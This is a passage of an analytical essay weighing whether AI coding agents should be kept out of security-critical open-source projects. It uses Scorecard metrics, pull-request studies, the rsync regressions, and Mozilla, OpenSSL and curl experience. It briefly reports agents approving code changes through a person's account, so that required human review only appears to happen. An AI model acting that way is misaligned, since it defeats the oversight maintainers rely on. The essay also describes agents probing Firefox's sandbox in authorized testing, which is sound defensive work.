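OpenSSF's FAQ explains why Scorecard doesn't simply ignore bots. Some bots make too many changes for people to review them all. But a bot that can change code unsupervised may be a security risk, because an attacker can steal its login, or impersonate it if the project doesn't require signed commits. OpenSSF wrote this with conventional bots in mind, but it applies at least as well to agents.

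The Code-Review check is stricter about reviewers and doesn't count an AI's approval, because that doesn't ensure that a second person understands the change. But the check relies on GitHub's records of approvals, so it would presumably have given full marks to Manji's startup, where agents approved some changes through his account.

The Branch-Protection check examines the settings that control changes to a project's main code. It has five levels, and a project must meet all of one level's requirements before it can earn points from the next:

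| Mark | What the settings must do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Prevent anyone from deleting the main code or overwriting its history |
| 6 | Require at least one approval before a merge |
| 8 | Require at least one automated check to pass |
| 9 | Require two approvals, and approval from the people responsible for the affected files |
| 10 | Cancel old approvals when the code changes, and apply the rules to administrators |

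Levels 6 and up include further requirements that Scorecard can verify only with administrator access. No level depends on whether a person or a bot wrote a change, or requires a human to approve it. Since GitHub now lets projects count approvals from its AI reviewer, a project could perhaps reach level 6 without any person reading its changes, yet lose points on the Code-Review check for the same practice.

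Even ratings of good practice don't agree closely. *DCI* (2026) introduces a nine-factor index of how much developers can trust a package. Across 92 popular Python packages, the index's correlation with Scorecard was only 0.40.

### Could a score set the rules for agents?

OpenSSF doesn't present either rating as a reason to restrict contributors. The Criticality Score is meant to identify projects that need help with security. Scorecard comes closer, since one of its goals is to measure whether projects comply with existing policies. But OpenSSF's guide to Scorecard says it isn't meant as a requirement for every project. The guide also warns that projects can reach the same overall score in different ways, so the score doesn't show which security practices a project follows.

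A company could reasonably use individual checks, for example by letting agents do more in projects where people demonstrably review every change. That rule would be about readiness, however, so the company would still need another way to decide where mistakes matter most.

For that purpose, a cutoff on the Criticality Score would miss many programs that people use directly. A defect in a password manager such as KeePassXC could expose its users' logins even if no other software depends on it. If the quiet library in the example had no dependents, its score would fall from 0.51 to 0.32. A browser with thousands of contributors would still score well, but because of its development activity rather than because it handles passwords and untrusted web pages. PageRank doesn't help, because it gives its lowest value to any package that nothing else depends on.

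The score doesn't count proprietary software that depends on a project, but this is easier to fix, at least for one organization. OpenSSF lets users add their own signals, and suggests data on internal use as an example. A bank could give extra weight to the libraries in its own systems, but the resulting score would be valid only for that bank, and those libraries' maintainers couldn't check it.

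Any cutoff would also depend heavily on the weights, and Pfeiffer notes that the project doesn't explain how it chose them. When Naveen raised the weight of commit frequency from 1 to 10, the score of the top project in his sample, moby, fell from 0.83 to 0.70, although nothing about moby had changed. With a cutoff of 0.75, the new weight alone would have exempted moby's developers from the rule.

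People can manipulate the signals too. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) examined the data behind four such ratings, including the Criticality Score. They concluded that a maintainer could easily fake commits, releases and issue activity. Faking users or contributors is harder because each one needs an account, but people sell fake GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project, for as little as €0.08 each.

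Swierzy and colleagues' most striking example is an attack on npm. In early 2024 a scheme called tea began offering maintainers an income based on how much other software depended on theirs. People responded by publishing packages whose only purpose was to depend on other packages. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 of these spam packages, about 2% of npm. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. When they also counted indirect dependents, none of the top 1,000 were spam.

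Indirect dependents are therefore a better basis for ranking projects than direct ones, although a determined attacker could build long chains of fake packages. OpenSSF says it selects the million projects for its weekly Scorecard scan by their direct dependencies, which is the kind of data the spam distorted.

Unlike a payment scheme, a rule for agents would give maintainers who wanted to keep using agents a reason to seek a low score. They could get one without faking anything. For example, if the quiet library moved its bug reports from GitHub to another site, it would lose its points for issues and its score would fall from 0.51 to 0.43.

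Agents can also raise a score without anyone intending it, because the signals count an agent's commit the same as a person's. Bots already affect similar measures. Swierzy and colleagues mention that React, a library for building web pages, uses a bot to close inactive issues, which improves its maintenance rating on npm. Suppose the maintainers of the quiet library adopt agents that make 20 commits a week, publish a release every two weeks, and close 500 issues in 90 days, with five comments on each. Under the original weights, its score would rise from 0.51 to 0.73 with no change in its contributors or dependents.

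With a cutoff of 0.7, agents could work on the library without restrictions while it had little activity, but would face restrictions once their own activity pushed its score past the cutoff. If the restrictions then reduced that activity, the score would drop and the rule would stop applying. As agents do more of the work on GitHub, a fixed cutoff could also cover more projects every month, even if the software that depends on them stayed the same.

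These problems are a reason not to use automatic cutoffs, but the numbers can still help people decide which projects to examine. OpenSSF reports that its working group compiled its own list of critical projects by combining the Criticality Score with Census data and security audit results. The group then discussed the candidates instead of relying on a cutoff. Swierzy and colleagues consider human assessment the most reliable way to judge how critical a project is. They recommend looking at how figures have changed over time and checking for contradictions, such as a package with many dependents but few downloads.

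A sensible policy for agents would treat many indirect dependents, or a place in the Census, as a reason to look closely at a project, but would never treat a low score as proof that a project doesn't need a close look. Someone would still have to read the code, because these measures, like the official definitions, don't separate a program's sensitive parts from the rest.

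## Whether agents' changes to critical code are more defective

The case for exclusion depends on agents' changes containing more defects than people's, or defects that are harder to see. Most of the evidence comes from pull requests on GitHub. There is also one well-documented case in a critical program, rsync, which many backup systems use. Its users blamed AI when a security update broke their backups in May 2026.

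### How projects received agents' security changes

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They searched the titles and descriptions for terms such as "password" and "exploit", then read all 2,598 matches. About half only mentioned such a term in passing. The other 1,293 were mainly about security, for example repairing a vulnerability or adding a login check.

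The projects had closed 1,130 of these pull requests, merging 695 and rejecting 435 (38.5%). The researchers compared these outcomes with those of pull requests that people had opened in some of the same projects, including 634 about security.

| Share of closed pull requests merged | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Security changes | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Other changes | 77.3% | 83.5% |

Agents trailed people by almost 18 percentage points on security changes and by 6 on other changes. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work.

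Pull request size, measured by description length, explains much of why projects merged agents' security changes less often than their other changes. When descriptions had 69 words or fewer, projects merged both kinds at about the same rate. When descriptions were longer, as they were for three-quarters of the security changes, projects merged 53% of security changes and 60% of other changes. The comparison between agents and people doesn't adjust for size. Its human figures also come from only 198 of the 520 projects where agents did security work, while the agents' figure covers all 520.

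Merge rates also varied widely among the agents. Projects merged 87% of the security changes from Codex, OpenAI's agent, which is higher than the human rate, but only 50% of Copilot's. Codex's descriptions of its changes had a median length of 42 words, compared with 336 for Copilot's, so Codex was probably doing simpler jobs.

Projects also reject changes for reasons other than defects. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that projects often turned down agents' security changes because the pull request had gone inactive or the change came without enough tests. A maintainer may also close a sound change because she distrusts agents, or merge a bad one because it looks fine. Merge rates measure how much maintainers trusted the changes, which may have been too much or too little.

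### What a scanner found

Rabbi and colleagues also examined the code itself. They started from the same 33,596 pull requests but used different search terms and had an AI model check the matches, which left 675. For each one, they ran Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns in source code, on the project before and after the agent's change and kept only the new alerts.

Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one alert, even though they were meant to improve security. Those 104 added a median of three alerts. One added 109, and the project rejected it.

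The most common weakness, with 306 of the 853 alerts, was an inefficient regular expression, a text-search pattern that can take so long on certain input that an attacker can freeze the program. Command injection was second, with 110 alerts. It can let text from a stranger run as a command on the computer. Another 87 alerts were for path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads the program out of the folder it should stay in. Command injection and path traversal can expose secrets or give an attacker control, so counting alerts understates their importance in security-critical software.

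The 15.4% figure could be too high or too low. An alert marks a pattern that is often dangerous, but some of the flagged code may be harmless in context. Scanners also miss many flaws, and the leading commercial ones missed Heartbleed. Showing that agents do worse than people would require a matching figure for people who did similar work, because people also write injection flaws and slow regular expressions.

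### Choosing dependencies

Agents have been compared more directly with people on one narrow decision, which version of a library to choose when adding or updating it. Some versions have vulnerabilities that are already public. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in the same 2,807 projects and checked the chosen versions against the vulnerabilities known on the day of each pull request.

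| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chosen version had a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those for which a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Removed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

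Agents picked a vulnerable version of a library one and a half times as often as people. Their mistakes were also harder to undo, because fixing them more often required a major upgrade, which can break the code that uses the library. The need for so many major upgrades suggests that agents were choosing releases that were well out of date.

Agents and people introduced critical vulnerabilities, the most severe kind, at nearly the same rate, between 7 and 8 per thousand dependencies. Agents' choices of dependencies introduced 290 of them, and people's introduced 305.

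Agents' poor result in the last row of the table may mostly reflect differences in the tasks that people and agents were given. People made almost ten dependency changes per pull request, and agents made fewer than two. That would fit with people doing more of the bulk updates that clear out old vulnerabilities. Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether the two groups had the same tasks.

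This kind of mistake is also easy to catch, because a project can check every new version number against a public list of vulnerabilities before merging, whether a person or an agent proposed the change. The finding supports running that check, but it does little to justify keeping agents away from encryption code.

### Results from older models

All three studies use pull requests dated between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them from April to June 2025. Developers in late 2026 use agents with newer models, so these rates describe older agents. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes per task. But if people trust them with bigger changes, more of the agents' work will be the size that projects rejected most often.

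Laboratory tests are quicker to repeat with each new model. In a typical test of secure coding, testers ask a model to write short programs and check them for weaknesses. Siddiq and colleagues cite early tests in which a substantial share of the programs worked but had vulnerabilities. Those results are older still, and they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

These tests mostly use isolated tasks, so even an excellent score from a current model would not show what maintainers of a critical program need to know: whether a change fits the existing code and the unusual ways people use the program. The trouble with rsync in 2026 came from that kind of mismatch.

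### The rsync dispute

Rsync copies files between folders or computers and transfers only what has changed. It dates from the 1990s, and backup products, storage devices and IT departments rely on it. Andrew Tridgell, who created it with a colleague, maintains it in retirement.

In the spring of 2026 Tridgell was receiving a large number of security reports, many of them AI-generated. On 20 May he released version 3.4.3, which fixed six vulnerabilities. Three affected only servers with unusual settings, but attackers could exploit two others during ordinary use, according to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*.

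Soon afterward, some users found that their incremental backups, which copy only the files changed since the previous backup, had stopped working. Page (2026) reports in *'Please do not vibe f--- up this software'* that one user's system failed on anything except a full backup.

One of the faults came from a security fix, according to rsync's changelog. On some servers, an attacker could replace a folder with a symbolic link, which redirects a program to another location. If the attacker did this just after rsync had checked the folder, rsync would read or overwrite files elsewhere. Version 3.4.3 blocked this attack by opening files in a stricter way that prevented access outside the shared area. But a backup script may give the location of the previous backup as something like "../monday", where the two dots mean "go up one folder". On servers with a particular setting, the stricter code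 also rejected these legitimate paths, which blocked some backups.

Users looking for the cause found dozens of recent commits credited to "tridge and claude", meaning Tridgell and Anthropic's AI model. On 30 May someone posted a complaint on the project's GitHub page accusing the project of "vibe coding", or asking an AI for code and trusting the result. The post contained a screenshot from social media but no bug report. It received more than 300 comments, including drawings of violence against the maintainer.

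The critics' more serious argument was about the pace of change. OSnews, a technology site, pointed out that rsync has about 65,000 lines of code and the recent AI-assisted work had added 16,000 lines and removed 6,000 within weeks. Most people had considered the program stable and finished. A reader replied that most of the new code seemed to be in the test suite, which users never run.

Tridgell responded in a blog post, apologizing to the users whose backups had failed. He said neither the existing tests nor his own manual testing had covered their setups, which he called "valid (but unusual) use cases", and that he had put the security fixes first. He rejected the charge of vibe coding, saying he had designed the new test suite himself, had Claude do the "grunt work" with cross-checks by Codex and Google's Gemini, and reviewed every part of it. He did not regret using the tools and planned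 to continue.

On 8 June, in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, Tridgell (2026) announced a version that fixed the faults in 3.4.3. The packager for Fedora, a free operating system, had already withdrawn 3.4.3, according to his comment on the page for a later rsync update (Fedora 2026). The rsync website gives two reasons why 3.4.3 had so many faults: the tests covered too little, and few people can try a security release beforehand because it has to stay secret until the day it comes out.

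Neither reason depends on who wrote the code, and an earlier episode supports them. In January 2025 rsync put out another security release, 3.4.0, which had no commits credited to Claude. It broke the option that preserves hard links (several names for one file), and the project issued 3.4.1 the next day. Debian's update had the same fault, and a user posted *A warning about rsync in stable* (2025) because the fault might affect people's backups. Version 3.4.0 also made rsync reject legitimate links between folders in some transfers. The project didn't fix this until 3.4.3, sixteen months later.

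The credits are a poor guide to authorship. Version 3.4.2 introduced a change that fills newly allocated memory with zeros, and 3.4.4 removed it after a complaint. Critics cited the change as a typical AI mistake because the commit credited Claude. Tridgell replied that the idea and the code were his own, and that Claude was credited because he had used it to tidy up a series of commits.

Rsync's developers expanded the tests for the next major version and brought more people into the team. According to *Rsync 3.5* (2026), a Russian news report, version 3.5.0 came out on 13 August with fixes for 33 security problems, each with its own test. Even so, Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.1 Fixes Path Regressions, Adds Protocol 33* (2026) reports that 3.5.1 had to repair several things that 3.5.0 had broken. All three episodes most likely happened because hurried security fixes to old code tend to break something.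 AI may have contributed, but the story alone can't show that it did.

### Counting rsync's bugs

One participant tried to settle the argument with numbers. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) covers 37 releases, two of which include commits credited to Claude. It collects bug reports from GitHub, the project's mailing list and its older bug tracker, and it calculates a rate for each release:

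bugs per 10 commits = (bugs ÷ commits) × 10

Version 3.4.3 had 23 bugs in 34 commits, or 6.76 bugs per ten commits, and 28 of those commits were credited to Claude. Its bug rate was higher than that of 26 of the 35 earlier releases, which put it at the 74th percentile. Version 3.4.2 had 4 bugs in 50 commits, and nine of those commits were made with Claude. Its rate was 0.80 bugs per ten commits, at the 31st percentile.

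The two releases with Claude averaged 3.78. Of the 595 possible pairs of earlier releases, 271 (46%) had an average at least as high, so the analysis concludes that the releases with Claude look ordinary. According to the analysis, the worst release in rsync's history was 3.4.1, which had a rate of 113.33 and no AI involvement, and nobody had complained about it.

There is a serious flaw in the method. The analysis credits each report from GitHub or the mailing list to whichever release was current when the report arrived. A release that stays current for a long time therefore collects more bugs, including old ones that it merely inherited. A commenter called aesthesia raised this problem on the discussion site Hacker News, under logicprog's post *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?*

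The project's release dates show how much this matters. The last column of the table divides each release's bug count by how long that release was current.

| Release | Days current | Bugs | Commits | Bugs per 10 commits | Bugs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.7 | 534 | 128 | 60 | 21.33 | 1.7 |
| 3.3.0 | 283 | 76 | 38 | 20.00 | 1.9 |
| 3.4.0 | 1 | 6 | 60 | 1.00 | 6 in a single day |
| 3.4.1 | 468 | 102 | 9 | 113.33 | 1.5 |
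| 3.4.2 | 22 | 4 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3.4.3 | 19 at most | 23 | 34 | 6.76 | 8.5 or more |

The release with the worst score was the one-day repair of 3.4.0. Its nine small commits can hardly have created 102 bugs. Users were reporting faults from many earlier versions, at a normal pace, during the fifteen months before the next release. Long gaps between releases also inflated the other high scores. Of the nine releases that scored worse than 3.4.3, seven had been current for at least 283 days and the other two for 153 and 82 days, whereas 3.4.3 reached the 74th percentile in under three weeks.

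Version 3.4.3 drew more than five times as many bug reports per week as 3.4.1. That supports the users who said something had gone wrong with it, but the weekly rate is also biased. Reports arrive fastest just after a release, as the six in one day for 3.4.0 suggest, and a public dispute makes people look for faults and report them. A better test would count the reports in the first 19 days after every release and exclude any made after the 30 May complaint.

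The defect rate per commit also depends on how developers divide their work. A developer who splits the same work into ten commits instead of two gets a rate one-fifth as high. In addition, a wrong word in the manual counts as much as a failed backup.

The analysis found no evidence that Claude made rsync worse, but two releases are too few to rule out a large effect. The data also don't support its claim that the direction of the effect is "not harmful". To find out whether Claude made rsync worse, someone would have to trace each of the 23 bugs to the commit that caused it and check whether Claude wrote that commit, tidied it or had nothing to do with it.

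One commenter quoted in the analysis thought, from a quick look, that one of the faults was a coding error from 2007 that a security fix had merely exposed. Another suggested that AI caused the regressions indirectly, because AI tools found many vulnerabilities, the maintainer had to make many changes quickly, and more changes meant more mistakes. If so, keeping agents from writing the fixes would not have prevented the rush.

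### What reviewers catch

The argument for exclusion also depends on review failing to catch agents' mistakes. Reviewers do take more care over security. In the study by Siddiq and colleagues, agents' security changes took a median of 3.9 hours to close and received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with about seven minutes and one comment for their other changes.

Still, people's security changes took longer, with a median of seven hours, while half of Codex's closed within about four minutes. Four minutes is enough time to check a version number, but hardly enough to follow the logic of a login system. However, review time is measured from when the pull request opens, and a developer who runs Codex may have read the code before then, so a short review time is only a warning sign.

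Rabbi and colleagues report that projects merged many of the pull requests in which the scanner had found new weaknesses. Some of the alerts may have been false, and reviewers may have judged some of the weaknesses harmless. But if any of the merged weaknesses were injection flaws, review failed to stop flaws that a free program can detect.

The best direct evidence is still the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants checking an agent's code often missed silent defects. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught more in a colleague's code. Reviewers miss silent defects in human code too, as they did with Heartbleed.

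One reason is that a reviewer mostly reads the lines a change contains, and the mistake may be in a line that should have changed but didn't. For example, earlier fixes to rsync had closed the symbolic-link hole for opening files but left it in eleven other operations, such as renaming and deleting. Tridgell found the rest only when he went through the code again after a related report.

Agents could make review worse even if their code were as good as a person's, because they produce so much of it. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reviewing the 16,000 lines added to rsync would take 40 hours, and a maintainer working in his spare time may not have that long. If each line is as likely to be wrong as before but gets half the attention, more mistakes will reach users. Limiting the size or number of changes would address this problem, for people's changes as well as agents'.

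### What would settle the question

So far nobody has shown that agents' changes to critical code are more defective than people's, or that they are equally safe. The studies compare agents and people on different tasks, and the rsync figures don't separate Claude's work from Tridgell's. Better evidence would have to come from an experiment in which agents and people work on the same critical code.

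The organizers would randomly assign real tasks, such as repairs and small features, to a developer, an agent, or a developer using an agent. All three groups would have the same deadline and tests. Reviewers would not know which group had written the code. The organizers would then follow the code for several years, trace each defect to the change that introduced it, and record how much harm it could have done.

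The experiment would have to be large, because serious defects are rare. Suppose 2% of people's changes contained one and 3% of agents' did. The organizers would need about 3,800 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Version 3.4.3 of rsync had 34 commits, so a project of that size could not supply enough on its own.

The experiment would also have to be long, because a defect like Heartbleed can stay hidden for two years. By the time it ended, the agents tested would be several versions out of date. Maintainers who want to know about the agents they have now will need faster methods, even if the evidence is weaker.

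Researchers could plant known defects in a set of changes, tell reviewers that a person wrote some and an agent wrote others, and count how many defects they find in each group. This would take weeks and would show whether people read agents' code less carefully. Singla and colleagues propose a similar test for dependencies. They would freeze a project on a certain date, give every agent the same task, and check which versions each one picks with and without a written policy. If agents choose safely only when they have a policy, a project could fix much of the problem by writing one.

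Researchers should count actual defects, whichever method they use. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) warns against easily measured stand-ins such as the number of lines written. Merge rates and bugs per commit are stand-ins too. Projects could help by recording what the agent did in each commit, because "tridge and claude" can mean either that Claude wrote the fix or that Tridgell wrote it and Claude cleaned it up.

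## What a ban would give up: finding and repairing vulnerabilities

The last premise in the case for exclusion is that keeping agents out prevents more harm than it causes. The harm prevented is hard to estimate because nobody knows whether agents' changes are more defective than people's. It is easier to see what a ban would give up, since AI systems have found hundreds of vulnerabilities in security-critical software since the autumn of 2025. How much of this work a project would lose depends on what it bans and whether its maintainers have time to repair the flaws themselves.

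### From a suspicion to a repair

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Firefox's developers use agents to find bugs in the browser. They pick a file or function, tell the agent there is a bug in it, and ask for a test case, a small input that triggers the bug. The agent reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, then writes and runs the test. If nothing happens, the agent can revise or drop the guess. If the browser crashes or misuses its memory, the developers have a failure they can reproduce.

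The other stages resemble those for any bug report. Mozilla removes duplicates, rates how serious each bug is, writes and reviews a patch, then tests and releases it. An agent can also draft the patch. Rerunning the test case shows whether the draft stops that failure, but not whether it breaks something else.

Running the test makes a big difference. When Mozilla asked older models, such as GPT-4, to look for vulnerabilities just by reading risky code, the models raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical at scale.

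This way of confirming bugs works best when the bug has an obvious symptom. Debian's faulty version of OpenSSL never crashed, and each key it generated looked fine. An agent might have noticed the problem by reading the code, but a test that only detects crashes would not have confirmed it.

### What AI has found in OpenSSL and Firefox

AISLE, a company that sells an AI security system, has used it to search OpenSSL for vulnerabilities. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the system found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities OpenSSL fixed in September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026. The 20 were three of the four fixed in September, all 12 fixed in January, and five of the seven fixed in April.

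AISLE has an interest in a high count, but OpenSSL's developers broadly support its count, saying that AI models discovered many of the vulnerabilities they recently fixed. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim to the original discovery of all 12 January flaws, but the company may not have been the only finder of every one. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of them to two AISLE researchers and someone from another company, Metadust. That flaw, like Heartbleed, was a missing check, in this case on values in a type of file that stores keys and certificates.

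Mozilla's numbers are larger. Throughout 2025 it fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. In April 2026 it fixed 423, most of which it had found with AI:

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model (fixed in Firefox 150) | 271 |
| Mozilla's agents, using other models or fixed in other releases | About 74 |
| Mozilla's other methods | About 37 |
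| Reports from outside | 41 |

One of these bugs had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20, although Mozilla and outside researchers had long tested the browser with fuzzers, programs that send it large amounts of random or malformed input.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, but one such bug isn't necessarily enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with limited access to the rest of the machine, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get out of it. Mozilla also rates bugs by their symptoms and doesn't generally build an attack to see whether it would work.

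The agents' failures also showed that one of Mozilla's design changes had worked. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's code, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable. Its logs recorded agents repeatedly trying that route and failing. The change blocked a whole family of attacks, which no number of individual patches could guarantee.

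### Attackers can use agents too

Anyone can download an open-source program and have an agent search it for vulnerabilities. An attacker has no reason to follow the project's policy on AI, so a ban restricts only the people trying to protect the program. This asymmetry argument is the most common objection to excluding agents.

There is good evidence that attackers could use AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Mozilla found serious bugs with models already available to the public. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed Mythos could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself.

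Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies also argued that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell AI, so their forecast deserves some skepticism, but the asymmetry argument doesn't depend on their timetable.

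How much defenders gain by searching for flaws depends on whether attackers would find the same ones. If they would, a defender who searches first removes the flaws an attacker was most likely to find. Otherwise, a defender could repair hundreds of flaws and leave the attacker's options almost unchanged. Separate teams do sometimes find the same flaw. Google and Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, and the joint credit for another OpenSSL flaw may be a second example. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that defects are finite, so defenders can eventually find them all. That seems optimistic for a browser whose code changes every day, though Mozilla plans to have agents check new patches as well as old code.

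The asymmetry argument is very strong against a project that refuses to look at anything an AI found, but much weaker against a ban on AI-written code. A project with such a ban can still accept an AI's vulnerability report and have a person write the fix, so it gives up only the AI-drafted code. CryptPad's developers, for example, already search their code with language models but don't let agents write features.

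### Who writes the repairs

Losing agents' draft patches would matter most when vulnerability reports arrive faster than people can fix the code. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which Mozilla says involved long days over several months. Many important libraries depend on one or two developers, who may be volunteers. If an agent finds 40 real vulnerabilities in such a library, the maintainer might take months to repair them, and an attacker with a similar agent could find some of the same ones in the meantime.

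According to Fort, about half of AISLE's findings in OpenSSL shipped with fixes that AISLE had written and OpenSSL had accepted. If that means ten of the 20, a ban on AI-written code would have left OpenSSL's developers with around ten more patches to write in about half a year. They could probably have managed that. They wrote other fixes themselves; OpenSSL credits Tomáš Mráz, for example, with the fix for the flaw that AISLE and Metadust reported.

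DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested repair more directly in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, and the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 (80%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 (61%).

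These figures are the shares of planted flaws that at least one team repaired, so they don't measure how often a maintainer who received a single draft patch would find it correct. The organizers also judged patches largely by running tests, which rarely cover every way people use a program. The systems are over a year old, and current agents would probably do better.

A maintainer can estimate whether drafts are worth accepting. Suppose writing a fix takes *w* hours, reviewing an agent's draft takes *r* hours, and a draft is correct with probability *p*. If the draft is wrong, the maintainer discards it and writes the fix anyway. The expected time is then

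r + (1 − p) × w

and drafts save time only if r is less than p × w. If a fix takes five hours to write, a review takes two, and 80% of drafts are correct, the average falls from five hours to three. If only 30% are correct, it rises to five and a half.

This calculation assumes that the maintainer recognizes every wrong draft, which the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often failed to do. A maintainer who accepts a bad patch to encryption code may cause much more harm than the two hours were worth. Drafts are therefore most worth accepting for flaws, such as a missing length check, that have a reliable test case and a small, self-contained fix.

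Rsync's users learned that a hurried security fix can do damage, and that risk exists whoever writes the patch. When an agent produces a patch in minutes, maintainers may want to release it the same day. They can still spend a week testing it, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### curl and the cost of false reports

Accepting AI-written reports also has a downside, because somebody has to read them. The best-known case is curl, which a great many other programs use to transfer data over networks.

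In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. According to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026), it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In the earlier years, over 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. From 2025 the share was below 5%, so the developers had to read more than 20 reports to find a real one, compared with about seven before. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, blamed an explosion of AI "slop", meaning plausible but worthless text, but said other reports had become worse too.

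Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. LWN, a Linux and free software news site, reports that he required people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did so, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He announced the end of the bounty on 26 January 2026, and it closed five days later.

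The project still accepted reports but no longer paid for them. Stenberg's announcement directed people to GitHub's private reporting feature or the project's security address. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In May he wrote that Anthropic was offering open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation.

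Pull requests remained open as well, and Stenberg said they had not been a problem. Nobody at curl needs to look at a pull request until it passes about 200 automated jobs. A written report has no such filter, so a person must check whether its claims are true. AI-written prose was a greater burden for curl than AI-written code, which is the reverse of what a ban on AI-written code assumes.

Mozilla saw the same flood of bad reports, but says the situation changed within a few months as models improved and its agents began testing their own claims. Curl's experience is therefore a good reason to ask for a test case and review reports without one last, but not to refuse AI-found vulnerabilities in general. This rule would delay reports of flaws like Debian's, so a project that generates keys would need an exception.

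### Weaknesses in the mathematics

The vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and Firefox were coding mistakes, which a patch can correct. A weakness in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even those coded without mistakes.

AI has begun to find these too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

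Such results vary in how hard they are to confirm. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack and check that it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtle speedup, which takes more work to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert may still have to check that it proves the right statement.

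On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers had independently discovered more serious flaws: mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Both discoveries came during tests of unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods.

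They also said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that NIST chose because they should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected methods, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Experts have tried to work them out from an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, noticed that the advisory told organizations to look for only some algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA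 Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives.

The statement also contains a version of the asymmetry argument, which is that American companies are not the only ones doing this research and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Reuters reported a day later that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any research that continues, including security clearances.

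That dispute is about who may look for weaknesses, and a library's contribution policy doesn't affect it. A maintainer who bans agents from the code will still have to deal with the discoveries.

### What an earlier move asks of maintainers

Library maintainers now have less time to do several years' work. The NSA (2026) tells operators of national security systems to list everything that relies on the older methods, replace what they can, and make sure they can change algorithms again later. Operators can't replace the older methods until the libraries they use support the new standards.

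Valsorda's list begins with key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. He wants to replace 256-bit curves there with hybrids that combine an old method and a new one, so an attacker has to break both. The change is urgent because adversaries can record traffic today and decrypt it later. Much software already supports the hybrids.

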